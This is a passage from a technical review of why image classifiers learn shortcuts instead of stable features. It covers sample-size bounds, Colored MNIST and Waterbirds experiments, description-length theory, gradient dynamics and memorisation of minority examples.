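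The general bound is weaker still, because it compares ĥ only with the best model in the class. Suppose the best model has an error of 2% in both groups. A model with no errors on the majority and a 40% error rate on a 5% minority would also have an overall error of 2%, so its excess error would be zero.

If the minority group is empty, as in the stars and moons example, a low overall error puts no limit on the errors in that group.

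With a perfect stable feature, though, the overall error e of ERM over a class with uniform convergence tends to zero as the sample grows. The minority fraction a stays the same, so the bound e/a on the minority error also tends to zero. Reliance on the shortcut can then cause large minority errors only in a finite sample.

### More data in three versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data ERM and IRM need. Under a covariate shift, where both have the same target predictor, their sample-size bounds are nearly the same for a large class, provided that the class contains this predictor and every environment covers the whole range of inputs:

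ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

IRM: (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ)

L is a limit on the size of the loss, and ν is the permitted excess loss. For one million models and a δ of 1%, the bound for IRM is less than 4% higher.

The ERM bound still holds when there is a confounder or an anti-causal feature. But the predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution uses the unstable feature, so ERM stays biased even with unlimited data.

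Their experiments vary the number of training images from 1,000 to 60,000 on the three versions of Colored MNIST described earlier. The table gives the error in the reversed test environment, averaged over ten trials.

| Training images | Digit determines label: ERM | IRM | Colour is an effect of the label: ERM | IRM | Confounder: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
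| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 49.6% | 67.3% | 47.0% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% | 67.6% | 44.9% |

When the digit determined the label, ordinary training largely overcame the shortcut once it had enough data. Images where colour and label disagree make up 90% of the test environment but 15% of the training data. If all the mistakes were on these images, the remaining test error of 8.2% would correspond to about 1.4% on the training mix.

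In the other two versions, ERM's error hardly changed with sixty times as much data, as the theory predicts. In both versions, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pooled training data would be wrong on 90% of the test images. In the confounded version, it would reverse its prediction from the digit's shape whenever the colour suggested a flipped label. The trained networks, however, were wrong on about 70%, so they had not reached that predictor even with 60,000 images. The experiment shows that the failure persists with more data, but not that the networks converge to the optimum for the training distribution.

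More data did help IRM in these two versions, because its objective has a different target. IRM outperformed ERM only with 10,000 or more images, and did about as badly with fewer.

ERM's bias can also be small. In a regression experiment with a confounder, Ahuja and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the desired ones. With 50 examples, it was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both. They attribute the match to ERM's very small bias in this set-up.

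### Ignoring a known shortcut

If limited data is the problem, telling the learner which feature to ignore should reduce the data it needs. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea. The paper assumes that each training example has a second label for the shortcut, such as the type of background. It also assumes that the label and the shortcut both influence the image but do not cause each other, that every combination of the two occurs in the training distribution, and that the features through which the label affects the image can be recovered from the image alone.

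Their method has two parts. One weights each example by

P(label) · P / P(label, background)

Suppose both bird types and both backgrounds are equally common, and the background agrees with the bird 90% of the time. Each majority combination makes up 45% of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each minority combination makes up 5% and gets a weight of 5. In the weighted data, the background is independent of the label, so the best predictor doesn't use it. The method also penalises differences between the model's internal representations of images with one background and images with the other.

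On the weighted distribution, the penalty shrinks the hypothesis class without excluding the best predictor. Makar and colleagues call this a "free lunch". For linear models, they derive bounds on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. With the penalty applied strictly, these are

without the penalty: A · √(B₁² + B₂²) / √n

with the penalty: A · B₁ / √n

A limits the size of the weights. B₂ limits how far inputs extend in the direction that separates the two average backgrounds, and B₁ does the same for all other directions. If B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4, the bound for the unpenalised class is 5/3 times the bound for the penalised class, so the unpenalised class needs about 2.8 times as many examples to reach the same value. The difference is larger when the background takes up more of the image. These are upper bounds, so the true difference may not match,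 but the penalised class is a subset of the unpenalised class and cannot be more complex.

In the clearest test, Makar and colleagues trained models on photographs of gulls and warblers whose backgrounds had no correlation with the bird, so there was no shortcut to learn. Each model performed about equally well across the test mixes, but the penalised models outperformed the others on every mix, including the one they had trained on. Using the prior knowledge that the background was irrelevant evidently reduced the amount of training data needed. When the background agreed with the bird 90% of the time in training, the full method did best, especially on test mixes far from the training mix.

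They also trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than one without (0.5 is chance).

| Training method | Same mix as in training | Sex and pneumonia uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
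| Weighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method beat standard training even on the original mix, where the shortcut was still useful. But weighting alone did just as well there, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalty reduced the amount of data needed. The penalty helped only after the shift. The averages come from five simulations, and standard training's results varied considerably between them.

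The method requires someone to know the shortcut and label it. *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification & Removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) relaxes this requirement by starting from a large set of extra labels and using statistical tests to find those that mark shortcuts. The tests would still miss a shortcut that none of the labels reflects.

### The cheapest description of the data

The bounds so far limit a model's error at a given sample size, but they do not predict which feature the model will use. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes a theory that does. The theory is based on *minimum description length*, the principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data.

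Imagine sending someone the labels of N photographs that they already have. One could send a predictive model first, then use its predictions to encode the labels. A model that gives the correct label probability p makes that label cost −log₂ p bits, so accurate and confident predictions make the labels cheap to send. A detailed model makes the labels cheaper but takes more bits to describe. Some of the cost of the labels is unavoidable randomness, which is the same for every model. Without it, the expected cost is

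total cost = bits to describe the model + N × excess loss per example

The excess loss is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the model instead of the true conditional probabilities. The model is encoded only once, while the excess loss adds bits for every example. A crude but simple model therefore gives the shortest total encoding for a small dataset. As the dataset grows, a more accurate model eventually saves enough bits on the labels to make up for its own longer description.

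Marty and colleagues consider three kinds of predictor. The first uses a simple shortcut, such as the background, and the second uses the stable feature. The third is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which can use subtle clues to infer which environment an image comes from and then apply the correlations that hold there. It predicts best on the training distribution but may fail in a new environment.

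Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut predictor takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.30 bits per example. The stable predictor takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.10. The environment-specific predictor takes 10,000 bits and has no excess loss.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Stable feature | Environment-specific | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
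| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Stable feature |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 21,000 | 10,000 | Environment-specific |

The learner's objective is equal for two predictors when N equals the difference in their description lengths divided by the difference in their excess losses. The learner therefore switches from the shortcut to the stable feature at (1,000 − 100)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 4,500 examples. It switches again, from the stable feature to the environment-specific predictor, at (10,000 − 1,000)/0.10 = 90,000 examples, so increasing the data past that point makes it less robust.

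This window does not always exist. If the stable predictor took 7,000 bits to describe, it would not overtake the simple shortcut until 34,500 examples, but the environment-specific predictor would overtake the stable one at 30,000. The learner would then switch directly from the simple shortcut to the environment-specific predictor.

If the stable feature is instead perfect, its excess loss is zero and nothing can overtake it. If it took 1,000 bits to describe, it would give the shortest total description from 3,000 examples onward. The theory is therefore consistent with the bounds in this case, and it also predicts that the number of examples needed for the switch depends on how complex the stable feature is compared with the shortcut.

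### Testing the predicted switches

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a modified Colored MNIST, with the same task but a larger collection of handwritten digits. The data come from two environments, which pair colours with labels in opposite ways. Some versions also have a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a different set of random patterns for each environment. The watermark identifies the environment, and therefore which label each colour goes with.

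For the switch from shortcut to stable feature, they left out the watermark and put a quarter of the images in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then indicates the correct label 75% of the time, while the digit always does. For the switch away from the stable feature, they flipped 15% of the labels and made the environments equally common. Colour alone then doesn't help predict the label, and the digit indicates the correct label 85% of the time, but colour and watermark together determine it exactly. To use that combination, a network has to learn 100 watermark patterns, 50 per environment.

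Nobody can directly count the bits needed to describe what a network has learned, so they estimated them by *prequential coding*. They shuffled every feature except one, so that only that feature could help, and trained networks on larger and larger samples. Each network had to predict the next block of examples. The estimated description cost is the total extra loss along the way, compared with the fully trained network:

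description cost ≈ sum over examples of (loss of the network at that stage − loss of the final network)

On this definition, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

To find the actual switches, they trained networks on the complete images and shuffled one feature at a time in the test set. The dominant feature was the one whose shuffling reduced accuracy the most. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the dominant feature changed had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. As predicted, the networks switched away from colour at smaller dataset sizes when it was noisier. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell.

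The predicted switches come from measuring how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn each feature separately. The high correlation shows that these measurements predict which feature the network uses when all are present, which is useful and not obvious. It does not explain why colour is easier for the network to learn than the shape of a digit. ERM has no term for the length of the model's description, so any preference for short descriptions has to come from the algorithm's inductive bias. In this theory, the sample size and the algorithm together determine when the switch occurs.

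The results also have limited generality. The candidate predictors use entirely separate features, so the theory predicts sudden switches between them, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features in between. In natural images, features overlap and many are only partly predictive. The tests used one small, fully connected network and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because estimating a description length requires training many networks from scratch.

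Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining could make the first switch happen with fewer examples, since a pretrained network already contains some of the structure it needs. In the invented example, if the stable predictor required 400 bits instead of 1,000, the switch would happen at 1,500 examples instead of 4,500.

### Using sample size as a diagnostic

These results suggest that researchers can investigate the cause of a shortcut by training the same kind of model on larger and larger samples from the same distribution. They would measure the model's reliance on the shortcut at each sample size, for example by swapping backgrounds. The mix of groups has to stay the same, because adding only minority examples would change the distribution as well as the sample size.

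If a model relies on a shortcut because data is limited, that reliance should fall as the sample grows. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, ERM's error fell with more data when the digit determined the label. If the Bayes-optimal predictor also relies on the shortcut, more data should not fix the problem and may make it worse, as in Li's two-feature model.

Reliance on the shortcut could also level off above that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so that the shortcut bias defined by Hermann and colleagues stays positive however much data the model has. This could happen because the model class cannot represent the stable feature accurately, so that even the best model in the class benefits from the shortcut, or because the algorithm keeps choosing a model that relies on the shortcut when a better one is available. Neither a small sample nor the training distribution would explain the remaining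 bias.

A flat curve is not conclusive, however. Under the theory of Marty and colleagues, a model can rely on the shortcut over a wide range of sample sizes before it switches, and the switch may need more data than anyone has. A falling curve doesn't prove that reliance will stay low either, since the model may later start relying on a complex shortcut.

Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a standard network's poor accuracy on this group could come from too few examples, the algorithm, or both. Collecting 1,000 such images while keeping the same mix of groups would require about 86,000 training images in total.

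## Why shortcuts are learned first and the stable feature late

The length of training also limits what a model learns. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, longer training corrected many errors in the worst-performing group without any new images.

Limited data and limited training time can both make a model rely on a shortcut. The model may have seen too few minority examples, or gradient descent may have learned the shortcut first and not yet fully learned the stable feature. Training on new examples at every step would separate these causes, because the model would gain nothing from memorising individual examples and would never run out of minority examples. If it still relied on the shortcut, even though a perfect stable feature was available and the network could represent it, the cause must be how fast gradient descent learns each feature.

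### The first step of gradient descent

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this in a task with four possible inputs. The stable feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut equals B times the label with probability p (the majority group) and −B times the label otherwise (the minority group). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

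The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least one. In this task, it ignores the shortcut for any p below 1. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent on data of this kind approaches the maximum-margin classifier, so the shortcut's share of the weights should fall to zero. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,048 examples, the share seemed to level off, and at a higher value when the correlation was stronger.

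The explanation starts with the first step. All weights are zero, so every example has the same loss and the same influence. The step moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature:

stable feature: 1

shortcut: pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the shortcut's weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the stable feature's weight. At this point, the growth of each weight depends only on how strongly its feature correlates with the label.

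Later steps give more influence to examples with small or negative margins, which favours the stable feature. But all the gradients shrink as the margins grow, so the correction is slow. For B = 1 and the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins, the equations have an exact solution for very small steps:

majority margin = log(1 + 2pt)

minority margin = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

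Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The stable feature's weight is half the sum of the two margins, and the shortcut's weight is half their difference. For p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time | Stable feature's weight | Shortcut's weight | Ratio of shortcut to stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
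| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.91 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

The shortcut's weight keeps rising towards ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.10 for p = 0.9. The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the stable feature's weight falls only because the latter keeps growing with the logarithm of time. Halving the ratio therefore requires roughly squaring the training time.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew*, and they prove a more general version for linear classifiers. It requires a perfect stable feature and a two-valued shortcut that is independent of the stable feature once the label is known. The stable feature must also have the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. The shortcut's contribution to the output, relative to the stable feature's, is then at most of the order of

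log(p/(1 − p)) / log(t + 1)

A lower bound also shrinks as one over the logarithm of time. Both bounds are zero when p is 0.5, and the upper bound roughly doubles when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

The effect here comes entirely from limited training time and would disappear with unlimited training. More data from the same source would change nothing, because the four-point training set already contains every possible input.

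In this linear setting, slow convergence explains lasting reliance on the shortcut, but it doesn't explain lasting misclassification unless the test data contain more extreme values of the shortcut than the training data. In the table, the minority margin is positive from the start, so the classifier makes no errors even when the test data reverse the correlation. A larger shortcut can cause early errors, because the minority margin after the first step is proportional to 1 − (2p − 1)B², which for p = 0.9 is negative once B exceeds about 1.12. But the shortcut's contribution to the output can't grow past 1.10 however large B is, and the stable feature's contribution soon overtakes it.

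### Duplicating the majority

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for statistical skew in neural networks. They had to separate it from *geometric skew*, their name for when the arrangement of the training points makes the maximum-margin classifier itself use the shortcut.

One experiment's control set contained two copies of the same images, one with an added shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. For the experimental set, the agreeing copy was duplicated until it outnumbered the disagreeing copy by 10 to 1. Repeating an example doesn't move any point, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same, but the average gradient changes and now favours the shortcut.

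This comparison covered two tasks. One used handwritten digits and a fully connected network, and its shortcut was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. The other used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet, a standard image network, with a coloured line as the shortcut. In both tasks, the network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to test images in which the shortcut's strength and its correlation with the label had changed.

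The duplicated images contain no new information, so the frequency of the shortcut must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that the mechanism also operates in networks. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the logarithmic rate may not apply to networks.

### Which feature grows faster

The factor 2p − 1 turns up again in a condition from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They analyse a network in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an approximation in which the network's output is linear in its parameters and its features stay fixed during training. In their model, the shortcut has strength β_s, the stable feature has strength β_c, and the majority group makes up a fraction α of the data. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if

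β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

With a majority of 95%, the shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the stable feature. It has to be twice as strong with a majority of 75%, and five times as strong with 60%. In the four-point task, the corresponding condition is (2p − 1)B² > 1, which holds exactly when the first step misclassifies the minority.

If the condition holds, the expected margin is initially positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. During this period, minority losses are above log 2, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability, and majority losses are below it.

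Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet during training on Waterbirds. They recorded its average output for landbirds on land, using the full photographs, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds converged much faster than the output for the birds.

The theorem establishes that the initial period exists but not how long it lasts, so it gives no reason to expect the shortcut to dominate at the end of training. The strengths are also unknown in the theory, and without a way to measure them in advance, one can only infer from the outcome that the shortcut was stronger.

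Li and colleagues argue that networks first learn the features that account for the most variance in the raw data. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour and label agree 90% of the time, they calculated that colour accounted for 25.4% of the pixel variance and the digit's class for 16.6%. The real gap between colour and shape is probably much wider. Because colour and label usually agree, the two classes also differ in average colour. This difference alone would account for about 0.8² × 25.4%, or 16.3%, of the variance, so the digit's shape seems to add very little.

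### Simplicity bias

Earlier work proposed that networks learn shortcuts first because shortcuts are simpler. According to Puli and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2020) proved that neural networks learn a linear function before a non-linear one during the first epoch (the first pass through the training data). Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that networks can rely on a feature that a linear classifier can extract even when a non-linear feature predicts the label better.

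This preference is usually called *simplicity bias*. It explains many examples, since a background's colour is easier to compute than an animal's shape. But Nagarajan and colleagues point out that theoretical models of it typically assume that the shortcut and the stable feature both predict the label perfectly. In that case, as with the stars and moons, no minority examples contradict the shortcut. Most of the datasets discussed here do contain minority examples, so the theory alone doesn't explain why those examples don't correct the model.

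Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later on.

They also give a task in which simplicity can't be the reason, because a linear classifier can use either feature. Each input has a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, a stable feature of size 1 that always agrees, and 298 coordinates of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 epochs, although its training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹.

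This classifier learns the shortcut first because the shortcut's contribution to the output grows faster than the stable feature's. After one step, it is on average 0.8 × 10², or 80, times as large. The growth rates don't explain the failure after 50,000 epochs, which comes from limited data. The classifier fits the minority examples through the noise that accompanies each one, so training does little to correct its use of the shortcut. With new examples at every step, the noise would not help, and the task would reduce to the four-point task with B = 10, where the errors are temporary.

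### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proposed a reason why the stable feature might stay unlearned. Under cross-entropy, an example with margin m influences the next update in proportion to

1 / (1 + e^m)

With logistic loss, each example's gradient is weighted by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the shortcut has given the majority examples large margins, they contribute little gradient for learning any other feature, even one that would classify them just as well.

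According to Puli and colleagues, the proof concerns logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights, again in the neural tangent kernel regime. It splits the network's representation of the training data into separate features, each with its own strength in each example. It assumes a special case in which each feature appears mainly in one example and only faintly in the others. In this setting, the trained model can depend more on an imperfect feature than on a perfect one.

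Puli and colleagues show that this assumption fails in their linear task. The assumption implies that the representations of any two training examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is far below 1 in absolute value. For two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value, the shortcut contributes 100 to the inner product and the stable feature contributes 1. The noise is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so the inner product exceeds 101 for about half of such pairs.

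Pezeshki and colleagues used their theory to derive a remedy, a penalty on large outputs, which nevertheless works on the linear task. Puli and colleagues conclude that it must work for a different reason. Their argument limits the scope of the proof but not the basic observation that confidently classified examples have little influence, which follows from the loss function alone. Proving that this can hold back a stable feature requires a setting with more realistic examples.

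### A shortcut beside an XOR signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) provides such a proof for a small non-linear network. Each input has d coordinates, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label with probability λ, the minority share. The remaining coordinates are random.

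The first two coordinates together form a perfect stable feature, which the paper calls the signal. But neither coordinate predicts the label alone, so a linear classifier can't use them. The shortcut is simpler because it needs only one coordinate.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and averages the results. Both layers start with small random weights and train together on the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy). Every step uses a new batch of examples, so the network can't succeed by memorising.

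The analysis divides training into three phases.

**Phase Ia** is very short. A neuron's weight on the shortcut helps only if it has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. In many neurons the two signs start out opposite, and training changes the shortcut weight until they match.

**Phase Ib** is a period of exponential growth. The gradient on a neuron's shortcut weight is proportional to its output weight, which itself grows with the shortcut weight, so each increase makes the next one larger. If η is the learning rate and θ the initial size of the weights, then roughly

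growth of the shortcut's weight per step ≈ η · (current weight + θ)

growth of the signal's weight per step ≤ η · (current weight + θ/√d)

where the second line leaves out logarithmic factors. Both grow exponentially, but the constant push behind the signal is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 coordinates. The signal falls behind at this stage only because of the shortcut's head start. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction follows the shortcut on nearly every input. Majority examples have a positive margin and minority examples a negative one of about the same size.

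**Phase II** takes up most of training. Let γ be the average size of these margins, and let ψ = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) be the network's confidence in the shortcut. The shortcut's weight then grows by about

η · weight · [(1 − λ)(1 − ψ) − λψ]

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the majority, which weakens as the network becomes confident, and the second is the opposing pull of the minority. They balance when ψ = 1 − λ, where the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right.

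Meanwhile, the growing shortcut suppresses the signal in two ways. First, the majority examples already have large margins γ, so their influence falls roughly as e^(−γ), as the idea of gradient starvation suggests. Second, the shortcut comes to determine whether each neuron is active. When it alone determines this, the neuron responds linearly to the first two coordinates, and a linear response can't represent XOR.

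According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. This holds after a number of steps that would have been about enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. The shortcut is therefore learned first and also prevents the network from learning XOR in that time.

### What happens when the minority doesn't vanish

The theorem requires the minority share λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so λ must shrink to zero as the number of coordinates d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for Phase II, where it ensures that the minority's pull never outweighs what remains of the majority's. Their analysis of Phase I also holds for a constant minority share, such as 10%.

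The theorem also describes the network at a particular point in training and doesn't rule out that it learns the signal later. Every step uses new examples, so training for longer also means seeing more data, and the effects of time and data can't be fully separated. But the failure doesn't depend on a fixed training set that the network could memorise.

For a constant minority share, the evidence is preliminary. In simulations with 100 coordinates, 10 neurons and 5,000 new examples per step, the network learned the signal when the minority was large enough. The shortcut's weight first grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn the signal around step 500. The network developed separate groups of neurons for the two features. It never fully dropped the shortcut, but in runs with a large enough minority it eventually classified both groups perfectly.

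LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with a calculation for a single idealised neuron. The shortcut's margin settles at γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). The signal's weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · γ*

and overtakes the shortcut's weight after a time of

log(√γ* / initial signal weight) / R

If the initial signal weight is 0.001, the formulas give these values:

| Minority share | Margin from the shortcut | Growth rate of the signal | Time until the signal overtakes |
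|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, these times correspond to about 370, 1,700 and 11,400 steps. The delay grows as the minority shrinks, but it is always finite. These numbers are only approximate because the calculation ignores interactions between neurons and the signal's effect on the margins before it overtakes the shortcut.

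The tendency to learn simple features first can partly explain why a network still fails late in training. Once the network is confident in the shortcut, it learns nothing new from most of the data, and progress depends on the rare examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If fresh data are plentiful and the share of these examples stays constant, the network should still learn the stable feature eventually. But if training stops during the long middle phase, this slow learning can look like permanent failure.

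### Random batches

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of small random batches to the noise such batches add to the updates, a more optimistic view than the XOR analysis might suggest. They model training as an evolutionary game in which each training example is a player with two strategies. The core strategy mainly trains the part of the network that detects the stable feature, and the shortcut strategy mainly trains the part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

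The game has two equilibria: every example plays the core strategy, or every example plays the shortcut strategy. Because the network learns the shortcut first, the core strategy has a low payoff while few examples play it, even if all of them would do better by switching together. With gradients from the full training set, the population settles on the shortcut strategy. Random batches can lead it to the core strategy instead, because some batches happen to contain mostly examples that play the core strategy, and these reinforce one another.

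Li and colleagues trained one network on Colored MNIST with full batches and another with batches of 128 images. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the examples' gradients still separated by colour in the full-batch network, whereas they separated by digit in the small-batch one. Accuracy on test data from the training distribution was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. If this 0.96-point difference came entirely from the 10% of images with the unusual colour, the gap on those images would be nearly 10 percentage points.

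But small batches also give many more updates per epoch, so the comparison may partly reflect training time. Isolating the effect of the noise would require comparing networks after the same number of updates at the same learning rate.

The theory also makes strong assumptions: that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist early in training, and that the loss is squared error, not cross-entropy. The result for random batches also assumes that the core strategy still offers the larger gain when all players adopt it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can fade in practice, and that learning too much of the shortcut early on may be hard to reverse.

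LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that stochastic gradient descent favours the shortcut, but their theorem is only weak evidence against the claim that random batches favour the stable feature. It requires batches so large that the random variation between them hardly matters, and the resulting updates are close to those from unlimited data. We can therefore infer little from it about the noise in small batches. The game also assumes that a subnetwork for the stable feature exists from the start, but this subnetwork fails to develop during the period that the theorem covers.

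The two accounts agree better when the minority is not extremely small. In the Colored MNIST experiments, where the minority made up 10% of the images, the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant later, much as in the XOR simulations. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour. Li and colleagues explain that colour alone can't classify every training image, so a network that relies on it has to use noise to fit the exceptions. This part of their account requires a limited training set, because noise memorised from one batch would not help with new images.

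## Memorised exceptions and oversized models

A network trained on a fixed set of images can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the stable feature. Suppose a network labels animals on grass "cow" and animals on sand "camel", and a few of its training photographs show cows on sand. It can label each of those photographs correctly by responding to details that no other photograph shares, such as a particular arrangement of stones. It then classifies every training image correctly, the loss approaches zero, and gradient descent makes almost no further changes. New photographs of cows on sand don't contain those details, so the network still labels them "camel".

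*Memorisation* here means fitting a training example through features that don't help with new examples. It is easiest when inputs have many dimensions. Two random noise vectors with 1,000 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so they are nearly orthogonal. A linear classifier can therefore add a multiple of one example's noise to its weights, which raises the margin on that example and barely changes the margins on the others. The classifier in Puli and colleagues' linear task fitted its minority examples this way.

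### The same shortcut with and without noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared two training sets that differ only in whether memorisation is possible. Each input has a core feature that determines the label and a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. They made the shortcut five times as large as the core feature so that the model would learn it faster. One training set also has noise coordinates unrelated to the label and the shortcut.

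Without the noise, ERM learned the shortcut first and fitted the majority group. Most of the remaining loss then came from the minority group, and only the core feature could reduce it, so the model shifted to that feature and generalised perfectly to both groups. With the noise, the model used the noise to fit the minority examples and failed on new minority examples. The shortcut's correlation with the label and the change in the test data were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference.

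Their theorem covers a linear classifier trained by ERM with a small penalty λ on the weights. The number of examples n tends to infinity, λ tends to zero slowly enough that λ√n still grows, and the shortcut agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. The classifier then fits the whole training set. If the noise shrinks to zero, the classifier relies on the core feature alone, and test accuracy tends to 1. If the noise has a fixed size σ in each of d coordinates, the classifier follows the shortcut on every new input when

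d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ · √(d/m)

where γ is the scale of the shortcut and m is the number of majority examples. The first condition makes the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, and the second ensures that gradient descent learns the shortcut faster than anything else.

The result needs two conditions that the theorem doesn't state. The core feature must be almost free of noise, or no classifier could achieve perfect accuracy with it. The number of noise coordinates d must also grow in proportion to the size of the minority group, because a linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels for at most about two random examples per coordinate. If d stayed fixed, enough data would exceed what the classifier can memorise, which agrees with the guarantees for ERM.

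Memorisation can also be harmless. Bayat and colleagues trained regression models on data with errors in the target values and varied the amount of noise in the inputs. When the inputs had a little noise, the model learned the true function and used the noise only to fit the errors. When they had ten times as much, the model used the noise in place of part of the true function. Without input noise, the model had to distort the function to fit the errors, and it generalised badly.

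### Memorising details unrelated to the label

A model can memorise a feature that has no correlation with the label. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied images in which the object determines the label and the background is independent random noise. After training, they showed the model a training image's background without its object. If the output correlates with that image's label, the model must have memorised the background.

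They analyse models that are linear in their parameters and fit every training example. For these models,

output for the background = output without that example + γ · (label − earlier prediction)

The first term on the right is what the model would output for the background if it had been trained without the example. The earlier prediction is what that same model would output for the full image. The factor γ measures how similar the model's representations of the background and the full image are, apart from what the other training examples account for.

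The formula indicates why the exceptions to a shortcut are especially likely to leave a trace. A model that follows the shortcut would get them badly wrong if it had not trained on them, so the difference in brackets is large. Bombari and Mondelli also show that the covariance between the output for the background and the label is at most

γ · √(test error) · √(variance of the labels)

Memorisation therefore weakens as the model generalises better. They prove that γ stays positive for two standard theoretical models of neural networks, and that its value depends on the activation function, the non-linear step applied in each neuron. When the background makes up half the input, one activation function they tested gives γ = 0.25 and another gives 0.004.

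Researchers added a frame of random noise to images of digits and everyday objects. As the number of training images rose, test accuracy increased and the model's ability to recover the label from the frame alone declined. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and ResNets.

*Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* describes a similar effect for features that occur only once in the training set, such as a name written on one image. Regularisation did not eliminate the effect. The networks also learned these features early in training, so memorisation can begin before a network has finished learning the shortcut.

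### Why larger models did worse

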